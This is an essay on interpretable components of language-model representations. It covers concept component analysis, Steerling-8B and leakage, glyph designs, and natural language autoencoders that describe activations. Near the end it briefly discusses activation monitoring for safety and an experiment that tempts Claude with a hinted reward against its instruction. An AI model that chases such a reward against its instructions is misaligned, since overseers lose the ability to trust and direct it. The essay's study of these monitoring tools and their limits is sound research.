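Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that models represent concepts as directions and use only a few at a time. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, tried to derive what the components should be. They assume that text comes from hidden concepts, such as tense or topic, each with a fixed set of possible values. Under three conditions, they prove that the vector f(x) from which a model predicts the next token is approximately

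f(x) ≈ A · [log p(zᵢ | x)] + b

Here p(zᵢ | x) is the probability that concept i has a certain value, given the text x. The brackets stand for a list of the logarithms of these probabilities for all concepts and values. A is a matrix that mixes them, and b is a constant. The conditions are:

- The possible next tokens have sufficiently varied vectors.
- The text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts.
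- Changing from one next token to another changes the probabilities of the concepts only slightly.

The first condition is easy to meet, but the second is harder because the opening words "The bank" could refer to more than one kind of bank.

If the formula holds, ordinary sparse autoencoders penalize the wrong values. A concept that is certainly present has a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0, while one with a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of about −4.6. A method that treats zero as "absent" would therefore get presence and absence backwards. Liu and colleagues convert the logarithms to something like probabilities before encouraging most of them to be near zero.

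They compared the results with the outputs of probes for 27 concepts. The correlations were about 0.70 to 0.80 for their best version, and 0.60 to 0.70 for sparse autoencoders. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose the probes to estimate the logarithms that it aims to recover. On 113 classification tasks with few training examples, their method often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. It did have an advantage on nearly all of the eight tasks whose test data differed from the training data.

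The theorem describes how concepts are mixed, but does not show that they can be separated. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that many different sets of components can produce the same vectors. Requiring most concepts to be absent can make the answer unique under further assumptions, but limited data and imperfect training often violate those assumptions. The theorem also concerns the vector at the end of the model's computation, so it guarantees nothing about the token embeddings at the start.

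Researchers can narrow the choice by specifying in advance what some components should represent. Tehenan and colleagues trained a dictionary of 64 components to rebuild token vectors, predict each word's grammatical role, and rebuild the word's vector from before the model added any context. Adjectives attached to nouns, such as "technical" and "major", made up 92% of one component's strongest responses. Another component was less selective, with numbers such as 400 and 1500 making up 63% of its strongest responses.

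## Can a model be built so that related tokens share named components?

Tehenan and colleagues specified what some of their dictionary's components should represent, but the dictionary described existing vectors. Researchers can also change the model itself so that it has to build its vectors from shared parts.

Shu and Nakayama (2017), in *Compressing Word Embeddings via Deep Compositional Code Learning*, did this to save memory. They gave each word a code of M digits, each with K possible values. Every digit position has its own list of K vectors. Each digit selects one vector from its list, and the sum of the selected vectors is the word's embedding:

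E(w) = E₁(c₁) + E₂(c₂) + … + E_M(c_M)

In their illustration, "dog" has the code (3, 2, 4, 1) and "dogs" has (3, 2, 4, 2). The first three digits select the same vectors for both words. Suppose that these add up to (5, 1), and that the last digit selects (0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 3) for "dogs":

- dog: (5, 1) + (0, 1) = (5, 2)
- dogs: (5, 1) + (1, 3) = (6, 4)

The difference is (1, 2). If "cat" and "cats" differ only by the same change in the last digit, their difference is also exactly (1, 2). The digit then works like the stroke for aspiration in Hangul, which makes the same change to several letters.

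If a code has M digits and each digit can take K values, M × K vectors are enough to represent K^M codes. For example, eight digits with eight values each need 64 vectors and allow 8⁸ = 16,777,216 codes.

Shu and Nakayama trained a network to turn existing embeddings into codes and rebuild them with as little error as possible. Codes of 16 digits, each with 32 possible values, reduced the storage for about 75,000 words from 78 megabytes to 1.23. A model that used the rebuilt embeddings to classify film reviews was right 87.37% of the time, compared with 87.18% for the originals.

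### Digits without names

The codes that the network learned are less tidy than the illustration. With eight digits, numbered from 0 to 7, they included these:

| Word | Code |
|---|---|
| dog | 0 7 0 1 7 3 7 0 |
| cat | 7 7 0 1 7 3 7 0 |
| penguin | 0 7 0 1 7 3 6 0 |
| go | 7 7 0 6 4 3 3 0 |
| gone | 7 7 0 6 4 3 3 0 |
| went | 4 0 7 6 4 3 2 0 |

The animals clearly have similar codes. But the first digit groups "dog" with "penguin" and "cat" with "go", and no obvious property explains this. "Go" also matches "cat" on five digits and "went" on only four. A longer, 16-digit code did better, with "go" matching "went" on six digits and "cat" on four.

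The digits have no names because training measures only the error in the sum. Training favours a vector that brings many sums closer to their targets, whether or not the words that use it share anything a person would recognise. The other digits can also correct for its errors, so its contribution may make sense only in combination with theirs.

Some words have identical codes. Toronto, Miami, Denver and four other cities share one, and "motel", "cruises" and "vacations" share another. Similar words end up with the same code because this adds little error, even though there were more than 200 codes available for every word. The sharing did no harm in judging film reviews, but a reader could not tell Toronto from Miami by their codes.

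### Features that cover neighbouring words

The method in *Learning Coherent Representations* aims to make the individual numbers of an embedding readable. It keeps them from being negative, so that each can act as the strength of a feature. It also adds a training goal called *coherence*, which penalises features that are strong on tokens far apart in the embedding space, and tokens that use features far apart from each other. A further penalty encourages a match in which every token has some feature that describes it well and every feature describes some token.

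Coherence pushes a component towards tokens that already have similar embeddings, whereas the penalty in a sparse autoencoder limits how often a component is active. A component could keep that penalty low by responding only to unrelated tokens such as "dog", "Tuesday" and "tax".

To score the features in their small language models, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.7 the ten tokens with the highest values on each feature and asked whether all ten belonged to one category. An average of 88 of the 256 features passed with coherence, and none passed when the embeddings were only non-negative. The test was strict. One feature with Scotland, Australia, Wales and Ireland in its top ten failed because the list also included "moving" and "located".

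The researchers used the model with ordinary embeddings as a reference. For each feature, they looked for a group of neighbouring tokens in the ordinary embedding that matched the feature's 20 strongest tokens. The average overlap was 45% with coherence and 22% without it. This measure somewhat favours coherence, because the method trains features to cover neighbouring tokens.

The three models performed similarly. The ordinary model predicted 52.9% of hidden words correctly, the non-negative one 53.3% and the coherent one 52.4%. Each round of training took about twice as long for the coherent model.

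About two-thirds of the features remained unreadable. The researchers did not expect every feature to be interpretable, because the model uses some of them to "merge" concepts. Many of the readable features also overlap. In one run, Claude labelled eight features "years" and six "two-digit numbers", and five of the eight year features had 1999 among their ten strongest tokens. A reader who sees a high value on one of the year features can tell that the token is a year, but not which year. All eight values together might narrow it down, but then the reader is back to comparing whole vectors.

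### Eight vectors for every token

Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, give each token eight vectors, which they call senses. These do not depend on context. The model represents a token in a sentence as a weighted sum of the senses of all the tokens there:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ · cₗ(xⱼ)

Here cₗ(xⱼ) is sense l of the token at position j, and αₗᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is its weight in the vector for position i. The senses stay fixed while the context determines the weights, so a researcher can see how much each sense of each token contributed.

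All tokens in iBERT share the same eight numbered slots, but each token has its own vector in each slot, so "dog" and "cat" have separate vectors in slot 3. A Korean syllable block also has fixed positions for its first consonant, vowel and final consonant, but the letters that fill them come from a short list. iBERT has no such list. A slot is useful to a reader only if it has a similar role for every token.

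After general training, Anand and colleagues trained iBERT to recognise writing styles, such as formal or sarcastic, and checked which slots were most active for each style. Slot 2 responded to humour, sarcasm, metaphor and offensive language, and slot 3 to misspellings and text without capitals. They named these roles only after training, as researchers do with the features of sparse autoencoders.

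The best version of iBERT scored 38.3% on a test of how well embeddings capture 45 groups of styles, compared with 31.6% for a BERT model trained on the same data. iBERT was only slightly better at telling opposite styles apart, at 92.8% against 91.5%. BERT was better at deciding whether two longer texts had the same author, scoring 63.5 against about 59.5, where guessing would score 50.

iBERT's advantage depended on training examples that separated style from content. When the examples showed only which texts had the same author, the score for telling opposite styles apart fell to 27.5% for BERT and about 8% for iBERT. The eight slots do not by themselves sort a text's properties into useful groups.

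iBERT has 171 million parameters, about 14% more than the BERT model, and runs about 2% slower. Researchers also have to train it from scratch, because an existing BERT model has no senses to build on.

### Named concepts at the output

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, named the concepts before training their model. The model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. They collected hundreds of millions of descriptive tags from millions of documents and merged them into 33,732 concepts. A classifier then marked which of these appeared in each passage of the training text. This leaves open whether they are the right concepts, a problem Wilkins failed to solve, though the list is much longer than his.

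The concepts enter the model in a *concept module* between its last layer and its output. The last layer produces a vector h for each position in the text, and the module splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a sum of known concepts, each with a learned direction and a strength between 0 and 1. The second, u, is a similar sum of three times as many unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The *residual*, ε, is whatever remains.

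To score a possible output token y, the model multiplies h by that token's output vector, W_y. The score therefore splits into the same three parts:

score(y) = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

Suppose k is (2, 1), u is (1, −1), ε is (0, 0.5) and the output vector is (1, 2). The known concepts contribute 4, the unknown concepts −1 and the residual 1. The total is 4, the same as the score for the whole vector (3, 0.5).

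This split is exact only because the residual is defined as the remainder. Choosing a few arbitrary directions in an ordinary model and calling the rest a residual would give an equally exact split. The module is informative only if the named concepts account for much of the representation and their names are accurate.

The module can also describe tokens. Multiplying a token's output vector by the direction of each known concept gives the token 33,732 scores, each named after a concept. These scores are close to a featural description, since related tokens should score highly on the same concepts. As a check, a language model rated how well the highest-scoring tokens for a sample of concepts fitted the concepts' names, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5. However, the scores describe the vectors the model uses to choose its output, not the embeddings it looks up at the start.

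### The cost of the module and the share it explains

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven general tests. Six other models of about the same size scored between 48.2% (LLaMA 2 7B) and 67.3% (OLMo 2 7B), and used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. All of them are far behind current models. They also differ from Steerling in their training data and design, so the comparison can't show how much the module lowered its score.

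Smaller experiments are more informative because Madsen and colleagues trained the same designs with and without the module. Prediction errors fell at a similar rate in both cases as computing power increased, so the module's harm to prediction did not seem to grow with scale. But the largest of these experiments used about 1/250 of the computing power used for Steerling. The very small models were also unusual because the module made up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling.

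Madsen and colleagues report that the module accounts for 87.6% of the output scores, rising to 89.3% after the model learned to follow instructions. They calculate this share by ignoring plus and minus signs:

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the example above, this gives (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1), or about 83%. If the known concepts had contributed −1 and the unknown ones 4, the result would still be 83%. A high figure therefore means that the residual is small, but it doesn't measure how much of the prediction comes from named concepts.

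Removing the residual would raise the share to 100%, but Madsen and colleagues tried this and kept the residual because the model was too much worse without it. Even without the residual, a reader would still have to interpret the unknown concepts, and the module doesn't show why the layers below it activated a particular concept.

### Concepts that share parts

Each known concept in Steerling has its own direction, so nothing requires "cat" and "dog" to have a component in common. Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, build such components from a tree of categories. Their method is for images, but the construction would work for words too:

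cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

"Dog" shares the first two parts and differs in the last. The sum is correct for any vectors, because everything on the right except "cat" cancels. So that the parts can be found in an image, Nguyen and colleagues adopt the right-angle rule that Park and colleagues proposed for refinements, and also want the subcategories to be clearly separated. They prove that a tree with L levels and b branches at each fork needs at least L + b − 1 dimensions for this. They put the minimum for WordNet at 38 dimensions, while the image embeddings they used have 768.

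The method then looks for a path through the tree that accounts for the image. An ordinary sparse method can describe a cat as a "vehicle" if that fits the data numerically. Nguyen and colleagues report that following the tree identifies concepts more accurately and names the image about as accurately.

The differences are harder to name than the categories. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that subtracting "bear" from "polar bear" leaves something like white fur, but the result could equally be ice, or both. The tree also gives each category only one parent, so it has the same problem Wilkins had with the whale. The whale shares the "animal" part with both the dog and the carp, but below the fork between mammals and fish it can share parts with only one of them.

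### When a component carries more than its name

Steerling's module is a form of *concept bottleneck model*, a design that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model first predicts concepts that people have named and then uses them to produce its answer. For a picture of a cat, the concepts might be "animal", "furry" and "short muzzle". The main objection to these models is *leakage*, which means that a component labelled with one concept can also carry other information that later steps can use.

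Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" component that also encodes gender. Suppose that its strength should be 1 for any text about sport, but the model learns to use 0.9 for men's sport and 0.7 for women's. A reader would see that both texts are about sport. Now suppose that the model's preference for "he" over "she" is

preference = 10 × sports − 8

where the −8 comes from a component that is always active. The preference is 1 for the text about men's sport and −1 for the text about women's sport. The model has used gender to choose a pronoun, although no component has that name. If someone raised "sports" to 1 in a text about women's football, the preference would become 2 and the model would favour "he".

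The module's reported calculation would still be correct, since raising "sports" from 0.7 to 1 does add 10 × 0.3 = 3 to the preference. The explanation is unfaithful only because the word "sports" doesn't describe everything the component encodes.

Training on labels does little to prevent this. The usual penalty for a concept that is present is −log(strength), which is about 0.11 at a strength of 0.9 and 0.36 at 0.7, so using the lower strength adds 0.25. Steerling averages the penalty over all 33,732 known concepts, which reduces the increase to about 0.000007. In the later stages of training, this penalty had the same weight as the one for wrong predictions, so the leak would lower the total penalty even if it improved pronoun prediction only a tiny amount.

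The labels also apply to whole passages and not to individual tokens. If kₜ is a concept's strength at token t, its strength for the passage is

1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

A single token with a strength of 0.99 brings this value to at least 0.99. In a passage labelled "sports", the strengths at all the other tokens can then vary almost freely, so a model could use them to encode other information.

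### Attempts to stop leakage

The most direct remedy is to replace the model's own strengths with the correct labels during training. Both texts about sport then have a strength of exactly 1, so later steps can't learn to use the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. Koh and colleagues did this at every step. But no labels are available when people use the model, so its later steps then receive imperfect predictions, which they weren't trained on.

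Madsen and colleagues began by using correct labels every time and gradually reduced this to half the time. In tests on a smaller model, going below half made the concepts' directions fit their names less well and did not improve performance. This would be expected if the labels were limiting leakage. But in the last stage of training they reduced the share of correct labels to zero, and the rating for fit rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77. They changed several other things at the same time, so neither result settles how much the labels help.

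The rating is also a poor test for leakage, because the highest-scoring tokens for "sports" could all be sports words while small changes in the component's strength still carried information about gender. A more direct test would be to set the strength to the same value for both kinds of text and see whether the model still chose the right pronouns.

Another remedy is to add components that can hold the extra information. Steerling's unknown concepts do this, since a model that can represent gender there has less need to encode it in "sports". Madsen and colleagues added a penalty for overlap between the known and unknown parts, but it changes only the unknown part. If "sports" already carries gender, the penalty discourages the unknown concepts from carrying it too but doesn't remove it from "sports". The penalty also detects only linear overlap. The measured overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55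 in the last stage of general training, then rose to 2.86 when the model learned to follow instructions.

Restricting each strength to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but a model with thousands of concepts could still use combinations of them as a code. It might switch on "gardening" in texts about women's sport. Training against the labels would penalise that mistake, though again very weakly if the penalty were averaged over thousands of concepts.

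### What happens when someone edits a part

A part that does what its name suggests should have a predictable effect when someone changes it. The designs differ in how well they meet this test, in where their names come from and in how much they leave unnamed:

| Design | Source of the names | Outside the named parts | Effect of an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional codes | none | everything | a known change in the vector, with no known meaning |
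| Coherent embeddings | a language model, after training | about two-thirds of the features | not tested |
| iBERT | researchers, after training | anything else a slot carries | weakens the slot's own styles, but others too |
| Steerling-8B | a list made before training | unknown concepts and the residual | often brings in the concept, but makes the text less fluent |

Anand and colleagues tested iBERT by removing one slot at a time and measuring how far examples of a style were from the average example of the opposite style. Removing slot 3 reduced this distance by 66% for the styles linked to it, such as misspelling. Removing slot 7, which they had linked to expressions of certainty and words such as "the", reduced it by only 7%.

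They conclude that the edits are local because the distances for other styles changed little on average. For slot 3, they report an average increase of 4%. But this is an average of percentages, so a large percentage increase from a small starting distance can cancel out decreases elsewhere. The average distance fell about 22%, from 0.414 to 0.324. Calculated this way, removing any of the eight slots reduced the distances for other styles by between 22% and 41%. For three slots, the distances fell more for other styles than for the slot's own styles.

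In Steerling, anyone can calculate in advance how removing a concept at the output will change each token's score, but the result can still be surprising. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted the concept "academic and commercial publishing", unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely because the concept had been lowering their scores. The researchers solved this by subtracting the concept only from the tokens whose scores it raised.

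Making Steerling write about a concept was harder. Madsen and colleagues added the concept's direction to the model's vectors in its later layers, and had a language model rate the resulting text from 0 to 2 for how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read. The averages over 72 concepts were 1.07 and 0.97. Naming and describing the concept in the prompt instead gave 0.91 and 1.59, which was better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module, however strongly the researchers added them.

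The model had learned to use these directions, but its training had never included one added from outside. Madsen and colleagues therefore added short periods of training in which they inserted a concept's direction and rewarded the model for activating the concept and choosing words typical of it. After this training, the ratings rose to 1.25 and 1.06, with a combined score of 1.15, about the same as the earlier version of the model had achieved with a prompt.

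## Could a person read a glyph drawn from a model's representation?

Steerling-8B gives each token a score on 33,732 named concepts, far more than anyone could read. To see a token's properties at a glance, someone could choose a few components and give each one a stroke. The script below does this with six made-up components, which do not come from a real model:

| Component | Stroke |
|---|---|
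| Animal | an upright line down the middle |
| Found at sea | a flat line along the bottom |
| Made by people | a flat line along the top |
| Food | a dot on the left |
| Carries people | a diagonal from bottom left to top right |
| Plural | a short upright line on the right |

Four tokens would look like this:

- dog: the upright line alone
- whale: the upright line standing on the bottom line, like an upside-down T
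- bread: the top line, with a dot below its left end
- ships: the top and bottom lines with the diagonal between them, like a Z, and a short line to the right

Suppose a reader who knows the key now sees an upside-down T with a dot on its left and a short line on its right. None of the four tokens has this glyph, but every stroke in it appears in one of them. The reader can work out that the token is a plural word for a sea animal that people eat. The token is "crabs", but "prawns" and "lobsters" have the same glyph, so the reader couldn't tell which of the three it was.

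Six optional strokes make 2⁶ = 64 glyphs. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each glyph would stand for about 780 tokens on average, and some would stand for far more than others. "Tuesday" and "because" have none of the six properties, so both would be blank.

The designer also has to decide how active a component must be before the glyph includes its stroke. For example, "food" might be weakly active for "whale" because some people eat whales. If the glyph leaves out the dot for food, a reader may conclude that nobody eats whales, but including the dot marks "whale" as food just as strongly as "bread".

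### How much a glyph can hold

A *bit* is the most information that one yes-or-no answer can give, so a glyph with 16 optional strokes holds at most 16 bits.

Compare this with a sparse autoencoder that has 16,384 components, the size that Gerasimov and colleagues used, and suppose that 20 are active at a time. Since 16,384 is 2¹⁴, picking one component takes 14 bits and picking 20 in order takes almost exactly 280. The order doesn't matter, and 20 components have 20! possible orders, so the number of bits is

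log₂ C(16,384, 20) ≈ 20 × 14 − log₂(20!) ≈ 280 − 61 = 219

This is an upper bound because it treats every set of 20 components as equally likely. In practice, some components make others predictable. If "whale" is active, "animal" probably is too, so a reader learns almost nothing more from seeing "animal". If each of ten components always appeared with a particular one of the other ten, the bound would fall to about 118 bits.

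For fixed token embeddings, the limit is much lower. Identifying one token among 50,000 takes only 15.6 bits, so 16 strokes could give every token its own glyph. But strokes used that efficiently would be as meaningless as the binary digits in Bochkov's codes. The 219-bit figure is more relevant to activations, which vary with context and can hold more information.

A glyph could instead show only the strongest active components. Showing three out of 16,384 would convey up to 39 bits with only three marks, but the reader would have to learn 16,384 different marks.

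There is some evidence that weak activity matters little. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons inside a model's layers are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do. The models they studied included ones that use only some of their parts for each token. According to a summary by the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in such a model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. For a representation with 16,384 components, drawing the remaining 8% would still take about 1,300 strokes.

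A large loss of ability can also appear as only a small rise in average error. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction typically makes the model as poor at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth of the computing power. The estimate is for the autoencoders of 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a glyph would show only a fraction of even a good reconstruction.

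Leaving out the strengths also loses information. Suppose "duck" has a strength of 5 for "animal" and 1 for "food", while "bacon" has 1 and 5. If the two directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity of the vectors is 10/26, about 0.38, yet both tokens get the same two strokes. The designer could show strength by making strokes thicker or longer, but readers would then have to judge each stroke's thickness or length as well as notice which strokes are present.

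### How well people read symbols with many parts

In 1973, the statistician Herman Chernoff proposed drawing each item in a data set as a cartoon face. One measurement might set the length of the nose and another the angle of the eyebrows. Researchers call such drawings *data glyphs* and have tested many kinds since the 1950s, including stars, flowers and cars.

*A Systematic Review of Experimental Studies on Data Glyphs*, by Fuchs, Isenberg and colleagues, covers 64 papers that tested data glyphs in controlled experiments. Faces were the most common design, appearing in 39% of the papers, and 18 papers compared one kind of face with another. Only seven compared a glyph with a table or text, so most of this research can't show whether people would do better with a glyph or with the word "animal". The studies also used different tasks and amounts of data, which makes their results hard to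 compare. In several studies, people did not perform best with the design they preferred.

The tasks fall into two broad groups. In lookup tasks, people read one value from a glyph. In the others, they judge whole glyphs, for example by finding the odd one out or grouping similar ones. A design that suits one group may not suit the other, because some visual properties are *separable* and others are *integral*. People can judge separable properties, such as the colour and position of a dot, one at a time. Integral properties are perceived together, so people tend to see the width and height of a rectangle as a single shape.

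When data is drawn as a face, the features may blend too much for a viewer to read individual values. Lowered eyebrows and a wide smile look like a mood, and it takes effort to see them as two measurements. A reader of token glyphs needs strokes they can tell apart to name the components, but blending can help someone who only wants to know which tokens are alike.

*Out of the Plane*, by van Onzenoodt, Vázquez and Ropinski, is the study closest to the token proposal. Researchers often draw high-dimensional data as dots on a flat map, with similar items close together, but a dot's position can't show everything about an item. The study replaced the dots with star or flower glyphs that showed between 3 and 13 further values. Each map had 100 glyphs, each 40 pixels wide, on an 800-by-800-pixel canvas. The data came from 608 public data sets, and 912 people took part online.

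People could still use the glyphs' positions on the map, and flower glyphs were better than star glyphs for finding items with unusual values. They could also read single values, but with considerable uncertainty.

The geometry of the two designs suggests a reason for the difference. In a star, each value sets the length of a ray, and lines connect the tips of neighbouring rays. If two neighbouring rays have lengths a and b and the angle between them is θ, the triangle they form has an area of

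½ab sin θ

Shortening a to a tenth of its length also shrinks the triangle's area to a tenth, although b has not changed. The same value of b therefore looks different depending on its neighbour. Petals are separate, so each one changes only with its own value. But they also widen as they lengthen, which makes large values stand out, so separability may not be the whole explanation.

Van Onzenoodt and colleagues describe an earlier study in which preferences again differed from performance. People found extreme values faster with star glyphs but preferred flower glyphs because the flowers were new to them.

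Another weakness of the invented script is that the long diagonal for "carries people" is much easier to see than the dot for "food". Two vehicles would therefore look more alike than two foods, even if both components were equally strong in the model. Colasanti, Borgo and Jones argue that a designer should balance a glyph's parts so that none dominates, and they developed an emoji-like data glyph through user tests to try to achieve this.

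Token glyphs whose strokes are either present or absent would at least be easier to read than petals of varying length. Readers could also practise for longer than people do in an online study. However, the flower's petals were already about to touch with 13 values.

### Describing activations in words

A designer who has a name for a component can simply print it. Some tools already give words for what an activation contains. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens, which lists concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. They also describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate calculation to each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor results. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

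Anthropic's natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the model. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of a token embedding and writes four or five short passages about it. The *reconstructor* turns those passages back into an activation.

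Copies of a model cannot do this well at first, so the researchers prepare them with examples. They ask Claude to read pieces of text and guess what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After this stage, they reward the verbalizer when the reconstructor gets close to the original activation, and penalise it for moving too far from its earlier writing style. They measure success by the share of variation explained:

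1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The preparation usually reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

A description can run to about 500 tokens. At 15.6 bits per token, it could carry up to 7,800 bits, but the true figure is far lower because most token sequences aren't sensible English. More importantly, nobody has to decide in advance what the description can mention. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions showed that the model had treated the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. A glyph would have shown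 the problem only if its designer had included a stroke for the user's native language.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty named a historical source that the text never mentioned. According to the Alignment Forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, 64% of claims about a text's general theme were plausible for Opus 4.6, compared with 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about other details.

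The post also reports an experiment on a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers prepared one autoencoder with Claude's normal guesses and another with guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After full training, the first explained 70% of the variation and the second 68%, but only 7.6% of the first one's claims were plausible, compared with 0.7% of the second one's. Good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true.

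One likely explanation is that a few correct words account for most of the variation explained. Even when Claude made up everything else, it usually quoted the end of the text correctly. An autoencoder prepared with only the final paragraph of each guess, which deals with the last token, still explained 67% of the variation. Training did remove material that had no use. A sentence about destroying Carthage, added to every guess, disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps.

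In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) try to reduce such errors by using two models. One reconstructs the original text from an activation, and the other answers questions about the reconstructed text, which a person can also inspect. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist and 9.3 points more of the details than the best earlier method. But recovering what a text was about does not show what the model that produced the activation will do with that information.

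Anthropic nevertheless sees a growing need for tools that read activations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes its interpretability team's shift away from fully breaking models down into interpretable components and towards research that can help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write reveals less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use methods for monitoring activations directly.

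A glyph would contain different errors from a written description. A probe or sparse autoencoder calculates each component's strength directly from the vector, so it is less likely to introduce a made-up detail than a model writing free text. The component's name may still be wrong or incomplete, but that error would be the same each time its stroke appeared, so a reader could learn to allow for it.

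### Comparing many tokens at once

Descriptions of 100 activations at 500 tokens each would total 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel, while 100 small glyphs fit on one screen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that running their method on every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

The researchers already trust a claim more if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens, because repeated claims are more often true. A row of glyphs above the text would let a reader see such repetition at a glance. If the stroke for "found at sea" kept appearing in a report about banks, a reader might notice it without looking for it, and could then ask for full descriptions of those tokens.

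For someone who knows what to look for, a computer search is better than reading glyphs. It can highlight every token with a strong "sea" component or sort all 50,000 tokens by their scores. Glyphs are most likely to help someone who wants to explore a few properties together and does not yet know which combination matters.

### An experiment with readers and a model

An experiment could test whether people can read the glyphs and whether the strokes predict what the model will do. It would use the token embeddings of an open model, because researchers can change those directly.

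1. Choose eight components that recur across several training runs, since many learned components do not. Design a stroke for each and adjust the strokes in a pilot study until none dominates.
2. Divide 192 people into three equal groups, and give each group half an hour of instruction with 40 tokens. One group learns what the strokes mean. The second sees the same information as lists of words, such as "animal, sea, food, plural". The third learns the glyphs after the researchers have shuffled them among the tokens, which makes them arbitrary symbols.
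3. Show everyone the glyphs or word lists for tokens they have not seen, as in Byrne's transfer test. Hide the token itself, and ask them to choose it from four options. Each wrong option should differ from the right one in a single component, so that a general impression is not enough.
4. Show 100 unseen tokens on one screen, again as glyphs or word lists, and ask people to find the one that does not belong. Record their speed and mistakes.
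5. Cross out one component of an unseen token and ask people which of four answers about it will change most when the researchers remove that component from the model. Record the predictions, then remove it and ask the model the same questions.

With 64 people in each group, the experiment would detect a difference of half a standard deviation about four times out of five. Byrne and Carroll's groups were much smaller, so their study could easily have missed a difference of that size. The experiment should also use many tokens and more than one set of components, so that the result does not depend on a few easy examples.

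In the third step, people with arbitrary symbols should score about 25%, because a shuffled glyph gives no information about a new token. People with word lists will probably score almost perfectly. Glyphs only need to come close to that score in this step, but to be worth learning, they have to produce better scores than word lists in the fourth.

The last step needs its own controls. Suppose that readers see the glyph for "crabs" with the bottom line crossed out and predict that the model's answer about where crabs live will change. Removing the "sea" component lowers the probability of the answer "the sea" from 60% to 20%, while removing a random direction of the same size lowers it to 57%. Removing the component therefore lowers the probability by 37 points more than general damage to the vector does. If the model also stops treating crabs as food, the component carries more information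 than its name suggests, which is called leakage.

If the answer doesn't change, the glyph was right about crabs but misled the reader about the model.

Removing a component is also a cleaner test than adding one. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to give an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of an activation and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model gave odd numbers more often, which they took as evidence that the description had captured what it believed. Šekrst and Geld point out that the edit might have worked like a new instruction saying that even numbers are penalised. Deleting the component "sea" from "crabs" gives the model no new statement to follow.

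This step also needs the group with word lists. If its members predict the model's answers as accurately as the people who learned the glyphs, the accuracy comes from the components and their names, not the strokes. The case for using strokes would then depend on whether they work better than words on the crowded screen.
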